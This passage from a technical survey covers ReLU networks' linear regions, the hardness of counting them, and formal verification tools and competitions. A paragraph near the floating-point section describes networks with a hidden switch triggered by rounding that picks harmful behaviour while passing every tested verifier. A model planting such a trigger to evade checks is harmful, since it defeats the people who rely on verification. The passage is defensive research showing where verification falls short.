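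A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions to NP problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

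Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. They use networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x),$$

with the signs of the weights chosen so that all neurons are on at some common point. In these networks the six counts agree. The common point rules out activation regions without volume, and no two regions have the same map. To see the second part, note that the map on a region is the sum of the $w_i$ of the neurons that are on. If two regions had equal sums, one could cancel the neurons they have in common. The neurons that are on only in region A would then have the same total as those that are on only in region B. But at a point inside region A, the total for A's neurons is positive and the total for B's is negative.

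So the number of regions is the number of cells the hyperplanes cut the space into, and Linial had already shown that counting those is #P-hard. The hard cases come from graphs, where each node $i$ has an input $x_i$ and each edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ has a neuron that switches where $x_i = x_j$. Within a region, the same end of each edge always has the larger input, so the edge can be directed toward that end. The directed edges cannot form a closed loop, because the inputs would have to keep rising all the way round.

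A triangle has three edges and $2^3 = 8$ ways to direct them, two of which form loops, so its network has six regions. The network's three planes share a line, so they make fewer regions than the eight that three planes in general position would make. For large graphs, counting the ways to direct the edges without loops is #P-hard.

Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is easier than counting its regions. For the function-based definitions, this takes polynomial time: one groups the neurons that share a hyperplane and checks whether their bends cancel. In $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, one neuron increases the slope by 1 at zero and the other decreases it by 1, so no bend is left.

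### Satisfiability inside a network

With two hidden layers, deciding whether a network has more than one region becomes NP-complete under the four function-based definitions. It remains trivial for activation regions, because a single non-zero weight in the first layer is enough to create two.

The proof turns any logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". True is 1 and false is 0, so each assignment of $n$ variables is a corner of the $n$-dimensional unit cube. Each clause has one ReLU that computes a penalty. The clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$" gets the penalty $\max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which is 1 at a corner where both variables are false and 0 at the other corners. The clause "not $x_1$" gets $\max(0, x_1)$.

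For the formula "(not $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or $x_2$)", the whole network is

$$f(x) = \max\big(0,\; \varepsilon - D(x) - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)\big),$$

with $\varepsilon = 1/(n+1)$, here one third. $D(x)$ adds up, over all variables, the distance from $x_i$ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Four ReLUs per variable compute it in the first layer, next to the penalties. The outer maximum is the only neuron in the second layer.

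The only satisfying assignment is $(0, 1)$. There, $D$ and both penalties are zero, so the output is one third. At the other three corners, a penalty of at least 1 makes the output 0.

The term $D$ ensures that the output can be positive only at points less than $\varepsilon$ from a corner. For example, no assignment satisfies the formula with all four clauses that combine $x_1$ or its negation with $x_2$ or its negation, but every penalty is zero at $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, so the output there would be positive without $D$. At points less than $\varepsilon$ from a corner, a clause that fails at the corner still has a penalty of at least $1 - n\varepsilon = \varepsilon$, which is enough to bring the output to 0.

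If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network therefore outputs 0 everywhere and has one region. If some assignment does, it has a small bump around that assignment's corner and more than one region. A fast algorithm for telling these cases apart would also solve SAT quickly. The problem is also in NP, because two activation patterns with different maps are a certificate, and linear programs can confirm that both regions have volume.

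The construction also shows what testing can miss. For a formula with 30 variables and one satisfying assignment, the network outputs 0 at all but one of about a billion corners, so a tester who does not know the formula would almost certainly see only zeros.

Comparing two networks is therefore hard. The difference between two ReLU networks is also a ReLU network, and the two compute the same function exactly when that difference is zero everywhere. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a "no" answer has a short certificate. Here the certificate is an activation pattern on which the two networks differ. An engineer who simplifies a network and wants every conclusion about the original to remain true faces this problem in the worst case.

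Estimating the number of regions is hard too. From a SAT formula with $n$ variables, Stargalla and colleagues build a network with three hidden layers that has exactly $1 + k \cdot 2^n$ open connected regions, where $k$ is the number of satisfying assignments. The network therefore has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least $2^n + 1$ otherwise. An algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than $2^n + 1$ would solve SAT, and for 30 variables even a factor of a billion would be small enough to do so. For two hidden layers, they prove a weaker version by placing many copies of the SAT network side by side, each with its own inputs. Whether the count can be approximated for networks with one hidden layer is an open question.

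These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that training may produce networks with fewer regions, for which faster algorithms might exist. That is possible, but having few regions doesn't guarantee that a network is easy, because a formula with few satisfying assignments gives a network with relatively few regions, and those networks are among the hard cases.

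Memory is less of an obstacle than time. An algorithm can count activation regions by going through all $2^N$ patterns of $N$ neurons, testing each with linear programs, and storing only a running total. Counting affine regions by storing every map already seen would take too much space, so the algorithm instead goes through every affine map whose coefficients are small enough to occur and checks whether some pattern produces it. Nobody has yet found an algorithm for counting convex regions that is certain to finish.

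### The refuted hypothesis

One result in the paper is no longer supported. Stargalla and colleagues concluded that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can count function-based regions in time $2^{o(n)}$ for networks with $n$ inputs and two or more hidden layers, where $o(n)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than $n$. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT (SAT with three variables or negated variables per clause) with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$, and the reduction turns those $n$ variables into $n$ network inputs.

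In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently of each other. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments, and whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. OpenAI's algorithm takes time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

up to a polynomial factor, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow.

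The lower bound for counting regions now has no support, but nobody has shown that it is false. Fortnow makes this point about all results that rested on the hypothesis. The new algorithms do not automatically count regions faster, because the reduction turns formulas into networks, and using the algorithms would require translating a network into a formula. Computational Complexity explains that such a translation for the travelling salesman problem needs so many variables that the new algorithm gives no speedup. The same seems likely for neural networks, since the formula would have to describe the arithmetic on every weight.

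The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results stand because they do not assume the hypothesis. The new running times are still far above any polynomial, so whether P equals NP remains open. Even SAT has not become easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into a computer's memory. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the SAT solvers already in use.

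### Walking from region to region

Most programs that count regions do so by visiting each one. They start with the inequalities that define the region around a chosen input, one per neuron. Many of these are redundant because the others already imply them. For each inequality, the program solves a linear program to check whether relaxing it would enlarge the region. If so, the inequality forms a face, and the neighbouring region across that face has the neuron in the opposite state. The program adds this neighbour to a queue and repeats the process for each region in the queue until none are left.

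In the small network, the region with pattern 110110 has six inequalities but only two faces, $x = 0$ and $y = x$. Crossing $y = x$ turns off the fourth neuron and leads to 110010, while crossing $x = 0$ turns off the first and leads to 010110.

Wei and colleagues prove that such a search finds every piece when the hyperplanes of one layer cut up a convex region. A segment between points in any two pieces crosses finitely many hyperplanes, and moving one end slightly makes it cross them one at a time. Each crossing leads from a piece to its neighbour, so a chain of neighbours connects any two pieces. Their program, AffineLens, applies this search layer by layer, first listing the pieces that the first layer makes and then subdividing each.

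Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, search the whole network at once and change one neuron at each step. The search relies on no two neurons switching along the same border, a condition that holds for all weights except a set of measure zero. The small network is an exception because several of its neurons switch at $y = 0$, so each of their inequalities is redundant given the others. Starting from 110110, the search would never cross the horizontal axis and would find only three of the five proper activation regions. A small random change to the weights removes such coincidences.

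Gaines and Bi also prove that, under the same assumption, a region in $d$ dimensions has at most $2d$ neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. Most of the linear programs therefore find no face. In their largest complete searches, on networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, a region had about ten neighbours but needed 64 linear programs. With about five million regions, one small network needed about 320 million linear programs.

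*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this work by examining only a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It cuts a polygon with the lines of the first layer, then cuts each resulting piece with the lines of the second, and continues through the remaining layers. In a plane, the points where lines cross determine the pieces, and an ordinary graph search can trace their outlines. This makes it possible to examine networks with thousands of inputs, including VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

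| Program | Network | Where it searched | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplineCam, Humayun and colleagues | One layer of 1,000 neurons, 8,002 inputs, random weights | Two-dimensional slice | 132,000 in 134 seconds |
| SplineCam, Humayun and colleagues | VGG16 | Two-dimensional slice | About 1,000 in 7 minutes |
| AffineLens, Wei and colleagues | One layer of 64 neurons, 5 inputs | Box from −1 to 1 | 2,149,855 |
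| AffineLens, Wei and colleagues | Four layers of 32 neurons, 4 inputs | Box from −1 to 1 | 2,294,901 |
| Gaines and Bi | Four layers of 16 neurons, 5 inputs | Whole space | About 5 million on average |
| Gaines and Bi | 128 neurons, 8 inputs, trained on house prices | Whole space | Stopped at 8 million |

Computing the regions on a slice gives exact results, but only for inputs on that slice. However, SplineCam also gives each region's activation pattern, from which one can write down the inequalities that define the region in the full input space. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists extending the method efficiently to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

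The number of regions grows rapidly with the dimension of the search space, and even a small digit image has 784 input dimensions. For a single layer of 64 neurons, AffineLens found 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and over two million with five.

Wei and colleagues define a region as a largest connected set on which the network is affine, but AffineLens lists one region for each activation pattern and never merges neighbours with the same affine map. Its figures are therefore counts of proper activation regions, and the number of regions under their definition may be lower.

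Rounding can also affect a count that is exact in theory. For one layer of 16 neurons and five inputs, Zaslavsky's formula gives 6,885 regions, while Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87 over their runs. A few runs must have missed a region, probably because a face was too small for the solver's precision. One missing region hardly matters for a count, but it leaves a gap in a proof that is supposed to cover every region.

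Often the property concerns only some regions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with networks whose output separates the safe states of a controlled system from the unsafe ones. Only the boundary between the two matters, so the search starts in a region that the boundary passes through and crosses only those faces that the boundary also crosses. The search finds every region it needs if the boundary is connected, but it can miss a second, separate part. Most verification programs go further and avoid listing regions where they can, by proving a property for many activation patterns at once.

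## 2017 to 2026: proving properties region by region

Formal verification of a neural network checks whether the network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step per pixel, and the property might be that the network gives them all the same class. A program that does this check is called a verifier, and it ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the set that violates the property), or no answer within its time limit.

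Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier that visited every region in the input set and solved a linear program in each would be sound and complete, but even small networks can have millions of regions. Later verifiers do much less work.

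### Reluplex

Most verifiers search for a counterexample to the property. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property is proved. The verifier combines the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property, then checks whether any values satisfy all of them. Without the ReLUs, this would be a single linear program.

The simplest way to handle the ReLUs is to build a tree of on/off choices. The verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, preactivation at least 0 and preactivation at most 0, then splits each case on another neuron, and so on. At each leaf of the tree, every neuron's state is fixed, so the leaf corresponds to a single activation region, and solving a linear program shows whether that region contains a counterexample. With $n$ neurons, the tree can have $2^n$ leaves. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call this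 the naive approach and consider it practical only for very small networks.

Their own program, Reluplex, postpones the choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs that repairs violated constraints one at a time. For each neuron it stores the preactivation and the output as two separate variables, which may temporarily disagree. It then repeats three steps:

1. If a variable is outside its permitted range, move it back and adjust other variables so that the layer equations still hold.
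2. If a neuron's output is not $\max(0, \text{preactivation})$, change one of the two so that they match.
3. If the same neuron has needed five such repairs, split it, and search the "on" case and the "off" case separately.

The search ends with a counterexample when every constraint holds, and with a proof when every branch has led to a contradiction.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, whose preactivations are $x$ and $-x$ and whose outputs $p$ and $q$ add up to the network's output $y$. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1, if one exists. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex sets $y$ to 0.5, and because $y = p + q$, it raises $p$ to 0.5 too. Now $p$ doesn't match its preactivation, which is still 0, so Reluplex changes that to 0.5 as well. This preactivation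 equals $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5 and the other preactivation becomes −0.5. Its output $q$ is still 0, which is correct for a negative preactivation. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found the solution $x = 0.5$ without splitting a neuron.

The main test was on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a failure in an encounter they did not include.

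For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved two properties about encounters with another aircraft directly ahead, where the network must never advise "clear of conflict". The proofs took 11 minutes per network on average for one property and 5 minutes for the other. Reluplex proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, taking 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a counterexample to a property of one network, which confirmed a fault that simulations had already shown.

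For the property about distant aircraft, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, although each network's 300 neurons have about $10^{90}$ on/off combinations. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the limits on the variables often fixed the state of all the remaining neurons.

### Bounds and unstable neurons

Later verifiers compute limits on each neuron's preactivation before splitting into cases. If a neuron's preactivation is between 0.3 and 0.9 for every input in the set, the neuron is always on, so its ReLU changes nothing. A neuron is stable if it stays on or stays off for the whole set, and unstable otherwise. Preactivations vary little over a small input set, so most neurons are usually stable. With $k$ unstable neurons, the verifier has at most $2^k$ cases to check, however many neurons the network has.

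Take the exclusive-or network from earlier,

$$f(x, y) = 2\max(0, x + y + 1) - 3\max(0, x + y) - 1,$$

and let both inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1. Then $x + y + 1$ is between 2.8 and 3.2, and $x + y$ is between 1.8 and 2.2. Both neurons are on throughout, so the whole input set lies in one region. The output there is $-x - y + 1$, which is between −1.2 and −0.8, and that proves it is negative.

The function

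$$b(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1) + \max(0, x - 2)$$

from the previous section takes more work. Suppose a verifier has to prove that $b$ is never negative for $x$ from −1 to 3. The preactivations range from −1 to 3, from −2 to 2 and from −3 to 1, so all three neurons are unstable. Call their outputs $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Bounding each output on its own gives $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 2$ and $z_3 \ge 0$, which proves only that $b \ge -4$.

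A better bound keeps track of how each output depends on its preactivation. If the preactivation $s$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the output $z$ is at least 0 and at least $s$. It also lies on or below the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, which means

$$z \le u \cdot \frac{s - l}{u - l}.$$

The three inequalities describe a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. Gokavarapu proves that no convex description based only on $l$ and $u$ can be tighter. For the middle neuron, the third inequality becomes $z_2 \le (x + 1)/2$. A linear program with the three triangles gives $b \ge -1$, which is closer but still not enough. The program reaches this minimum at $x = 1$, for example, where the triangle allows $z_2 = 1$ although the real neuron outputs 0. The real network outputs 1 there, so this is not a counterexample, and the verifier has to split.

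It splits the middle neuron:

- If the neuron is off, $z_2 = 0$. The outputs $z_1$ and $z_3$ are never negative, so neither is $b$.
- If the neuron is on, $z_2 = x - 1$. Since $z_1 \ge x$ and $z_3 \ge x - 2$, we get $b \ge x - 2(x - 1) + (x - 2) = 0$.

Two cases were enough to complete the proof, although three unstable neurons allow eight combinations, four of which occur as regions between −1 and 3. Each case covers two regions, and the verifier never had to find the boundaries between regions.

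Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four ReLUs, where the first lower bound is −7 and the property requires a bound of at least 0. Four splits produce five cases that all pass, whereas a full search would have 16. If an engineer later changes the weights slightly, the proof no longer applies, but the same splits often still work well. By reusing them, Ugare and colleagues verified updated image classifiers 2.4 times as fast on average.

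A split can also make other neurons stable, as it did for the third neuron of $b$ in the "off" case. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for newly stable neurons after each split. In the paper's small example, a first estimate puts one preactivation between −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program raises the lower limit to 0, so this neuron never needs splitting. For networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, verifiers often cut the input set into smaller boxes instead, because more neurons are stable on each box.

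### Searching outward from a point and along a line

GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis introduced in 2019, finds the distance from a given input to the nearest point where the class changes, whereas branch and bound needs an input set chosen in advance. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input and lists the region's faces and any decision boundary inside it, with their distances from the input. It then takes the nearest item on the list. If that item is a face, GeoCert enters the region behind it, adds that region's faces and decision boundaries to the list, and repeats the step. If it is a decision boundary, GeoCert stops, because every point closer to the input has the same class.

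In the exclusive-or network, the output at $(0.2, 0.2)$ is 0.6. The nearest face is the line $x + y = 0$, at a distance of 0.28, and the decision boundary $x + y = 1$ is 0.42 away. GeoCert crosses the face first because it is closer. The region on the other side has its own decision boundary at $x + y = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, which is 0.64 away. The next item on the list is therefore the boundary at 0.42, and the search ends there. The output is positive at every point less than 0.42 from $(0.2, 0.2)$, and these points lie in two regions.

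The method has to examine every region that comes closer to the input than the nearest decision boundary, and for an image there can be a great many. But stopping it at any time still gives a proven safe radius, equal to the distance it has reached so far.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (also in 2019) showed how to analyse a network exactly along a line. Each first-layer preactivation then depends only on the position along the line, so one equation per neuron gives the point where it switches. Between these points the second-layer preactivations are affine, so the same step gives their switching points, and it can be repeated for each later layer. Along the segment from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, the exclusive-or network changes its affine map at $(-0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0, 0)$. In order along the segment, the outputs at the first end, these two points and the second end are −1, −1, 1 and −1. These four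 values determine the output everywhere on the segment, because it changes linearly between neighbouring points.

Their tool SyReNN extends this to planes. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists it among methods that compute the region structure explicitly. In the ACAS Xu work, Katz and colleagues mapped the network's advice from sampled points and warned that points in between might get the wrong advice. An exact map covers those points too, although each map varies only two of the network's five input variables.

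### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems every year. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Thirteen tools competed in July 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN computes bounds on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound.

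The table gives a selection. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Weights | Input sets | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 aircraft measurements | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Boxes in 30 dimensions | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CORA, small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | Images near a given image | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
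| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Images near a given image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | Images near a given image | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | Changes to between 1 and 150,528 pixels | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, many in a few seconds. Reluplex had taken hours or days on the same networks. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

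The number of weights in a network poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The best tool solved every problem for VGG16 but only 80% for CIFAR-100, whose networks are about forty times smaller. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes them harder to verify. The difficulty of a proof, like the number of activation regions, therefore depends on how a network is written.

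Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete, by turning logical formulas into networks. Tools can still solve some problems built this way. A VNN-COMP benchmark uses random formulas of up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 of its problems, with time limits averaging 100 seconds per problem.

For image classifiers, these proofs extend a test result only to images nearly identical to the tested one. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained to make such proofs possible. The best of them on one common task classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The other correct answers have no such guarantee, and each new photograph needs its own proof.

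Proofs about the sentence classifiers have another limit. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs then classifies the list. To build an input set, the benchmark's designers generated variants of a sentence and took the smallest box that contains the lists for all of them. The proof covers only the small network on that box, not the language model, and a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box.

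### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. A user who needs a guarantee would rather not have to trust any of these tools' code.

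A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists needs more evidence. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the verifier Marabou records its search as a proof tree that branches at every split. A proof checker confirms that each split covers both states of a neuron and that every branch ends in a contradiction.

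Gokavarapu's work from December 2025 sets out what the end of a branch should contain. The constraints there have the form $Av \le b$, where $v$ lists all the variables and the negated property is one of the constraints. The certificate is again a list of multipliers, here called $y$, with

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^\top A = 0, \qquad y^\top b < 0.$$

Multiplying each constraint by its number in $y$ and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves the false statement that 0 is at most some negative number. So no values of the variables satisfy all the constraints, and the branch contains no counterexample.

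The proof about $b$ works this way, except that it ends with $0 < 0$ because the negated property is a strict inequality. Suppose the middle neuron is on and the output is negative, so that $z_1 - 2(x - 1) + z_3 < 0$. Adding $x - z_1 \le 0$ and $(x - 2) - z_3 \le 0$, each with multiplier 1, cancels $x$, $z_1$ and $z_3$ and leaves $0 < 0$.

Gokavarapu also proves that a branch with $d$ variables never needs more than $d + 1$ non-zero multipliers. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, the time to check a certificate grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers involved. But the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces the size of such proofs by deleting intermediate results that the final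 contradiction doesn't use. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. The competition does not yet require them, so most of its "proved" results still depend on trust in the tools.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

All these proofs are about networks that calculate with real numbers. Deployed networks almost always use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which is 0 in double precision when computed from left to right, because $2^{53} + 1$ has too many digits. Reordered as $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$, it is 1. The result can also depend on the precision, since $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

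On a real computer, two inputs in the same region do not go through exactly the same affine map, because rounding affects them differently. Rounding can even switch a neuron on or off if its preactivation is very close to zero.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can exploit them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct adversarial images that violate the guarantee of a verifier that ignores rounding. Szász and colleagues go further and build networks with a hidden switch triggered by rounding. For instance, part of a network can compute $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which gives 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 in single precision, and later layers can use the result to choose between harmless and harmful behaviour. Every verifier they tested accepted such networks, because the networks do have the property in exact arithmetic.

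A verifier can do its own arithmetic carefully and still be wrong about the deployed network. Many verifiers round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the exact value lies between them. For $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, a verifier that works in double precision finds that both bounds are exactly 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a network deployed in single precision outputs 0.

The problem also affects how to judge a counterexample. VNN-COMP's organisers used to accept counterexamples that met the requirements only to within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. From 2026, a counterexample must meet the requirements exactly, in a fixed software environment, to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems.

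One response is to verify the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed code, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses guarantees of this kind. This is harder when a parallel processor adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound then. Networks could instead be deployed with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising route to proofs that hold in practice, because the rounding error has a known limit.

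A safety margin may be enough to allow for rounding error if nobody has tampered with the network. The exclusive-or network's output stays below −0.8 when both inputs are between 0.9 and 1.1, and single-precision rounding changes it by far less than 0.8, so the computed output is also negative. The proof that $b$ is never negative has no margin, because $b$ is exactly 0 on its flat parts, and a rounding error could make the computed output slightly negative. If the network comes from an untrusted source, even a wide margin is not enough without a proven limit on the rounding error.

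## 2019 to 2026: how many regions trained networks have, and how large they are

Networks in use don't have the weights that produce the maximum number of regions, so Boris Hanin and David Rolnick studied networks with random weights and followed them through training. Their *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) extends the result to inputs of any dimension.

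### Why a random network has few regions

When the input is a single number, a region can end only where some neuron switches. If a neuron's preactivation is $z(x) - t$, where the threshold $t$ is the negative of its bias, the neuron switches where $z$ crosses $t$. The number of regions in an interval is at most one plus the total number of these crossings across all neurons. For a neuron to have many crossings, its $z$ has to oscillate around $t$.

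Suppose $t$ is random, with probability density $\rho$. For a given $z$, the expected number of crossings in an interval $I$ is

$$\int_I |z'(x)|\,\rho(z(x))\,dx.$$

If the slope of $z$ never exceeds $C_{\text{grad}}$ and the density never exceeds $C_{\text{bias}}$, this is at most $C_{\text{grad}}C_{\text{bias}}$ times the length of the interval. This limit is the same for a neuron in the tenth layer as for one in the first, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of regions instead of multiplying the number already there.

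The ten repeated tent maps avoid this limit because their slopes are steep. In the tenth layer, the neuron with threshold $\tfrac{1}{2}$ receives the ninefold tent map, whose slope is 512 or −512 everywhere, and it switches 512 times as the input goes from 0 to 1. A neuron could also switch often with a gentle slope if $z$ oscillated within a narrow range that contained the threshold. Random weights rarely produce either arrangement. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, most of its pieces disappeared.

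For a network with $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the theorem in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* limits the expected number of activation regions in a cube, divided by the cube's volume, to at most

$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!} \;\text{ if } N \ge d, \qquad 2^N \;\text{ if } N \le d.$$

The cube must be larger than a certain minimum size. The constant $T$ depends on $C_{\text{grad}}$ and $C_{\text{bias}}$ but not directly on depth.

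The theorem has four assumptions about the random weights and biases:

1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. The biases have one too, even when all the weights are known.
3. For every neuron, input and whole number $m \ge 1$, the average of $\|\nabla z(x)\|^m$ is at most $C_{\text{grad}}^m$, where $\nabla z(x)$ is the gradient of $z$.
4. The joint density of any $k$ biases, given everything else, is at most $C_{\text{bias}}^k$.

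Connections also cannot share weights, which excludes convolutional layers. Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for those layers but have not checked the details.

Wide networks meet these conditions when their weights are initialized in the usual way. The theorem also applies during training, but nobody has proved that $C_{\text{grad}}$ and $C_{\text{bias}}$ stay small then. If they grow, the bound may become useless, so we need experiments to find out whether trained networks have few regions.

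### Counts before and after training

With $T = 1$, the bound is close to Zaslavsky's count for a single layer of $N$ neurons when $N$ is much larger than $d$. Hanin and Rolnick therefore expected deep and shallow networks with the same number of neurons to have about equally many regions before training. In a plane, that number is about $N^2/2$.

They tested this on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, by counting the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The predicted count for a network with three layers of 20 neurons was about $60^2/2 = 1{,}800$ regions per plane, and the measured counts started near that. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), they fell slightly and then recovered. Montúfar's construction gives weights with which a network of the same size cuts a plane into at least 2,110,000 regions.

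Hanin and Rolnick found about as many regions along a line as the network had neurons, both before and after training, in networks that learned to classify 95% to 98% of test digits correctly. In *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, Qi and Wei (2023) repeated these counts on networks with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons and got much the same result.

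Gaines and Bi trained networks to tell apart three clusters of random points and counted every region, which allows a check with more inputs. The table compares their average counts with those given by Zaslavsky's formula for one layer with the same number of neurons.

| Hidden layers | Four inputs: counted | Four inputs: one layer | Five inputs: counted | Five inputs: one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
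| Two of 16 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| Three of 16 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| Four of 16 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

With four inputs, the trained deep networks had region counts within 10% of the single-layer network's, although four layers of 16 neurons could produce at least 42 billion regions. The counts differed more for the deepest networks with five inputs, and they did not agree for very narrow networks. With four inputs, four layers of four neurons averaged 448 regions, against 2,517 for one layer of 16, as expected from the bottleneck effect.

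These tasks may have been too easy to require more regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* tests this possibility with tasks that require memorization. In one, Hanin and Rolnick replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can learn only image by image. A network with 96 neurons should have about 96 regions along a line, and its final count was slightly higher when more of the labels were random. In another, the same kind of network learned random labels for random points in a plane. The number of regions started near the predicted $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ and rose somewhat during training, but never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value, whatever the learning rate. On the hardest version, the network failed to learn at all and the count did not rise.

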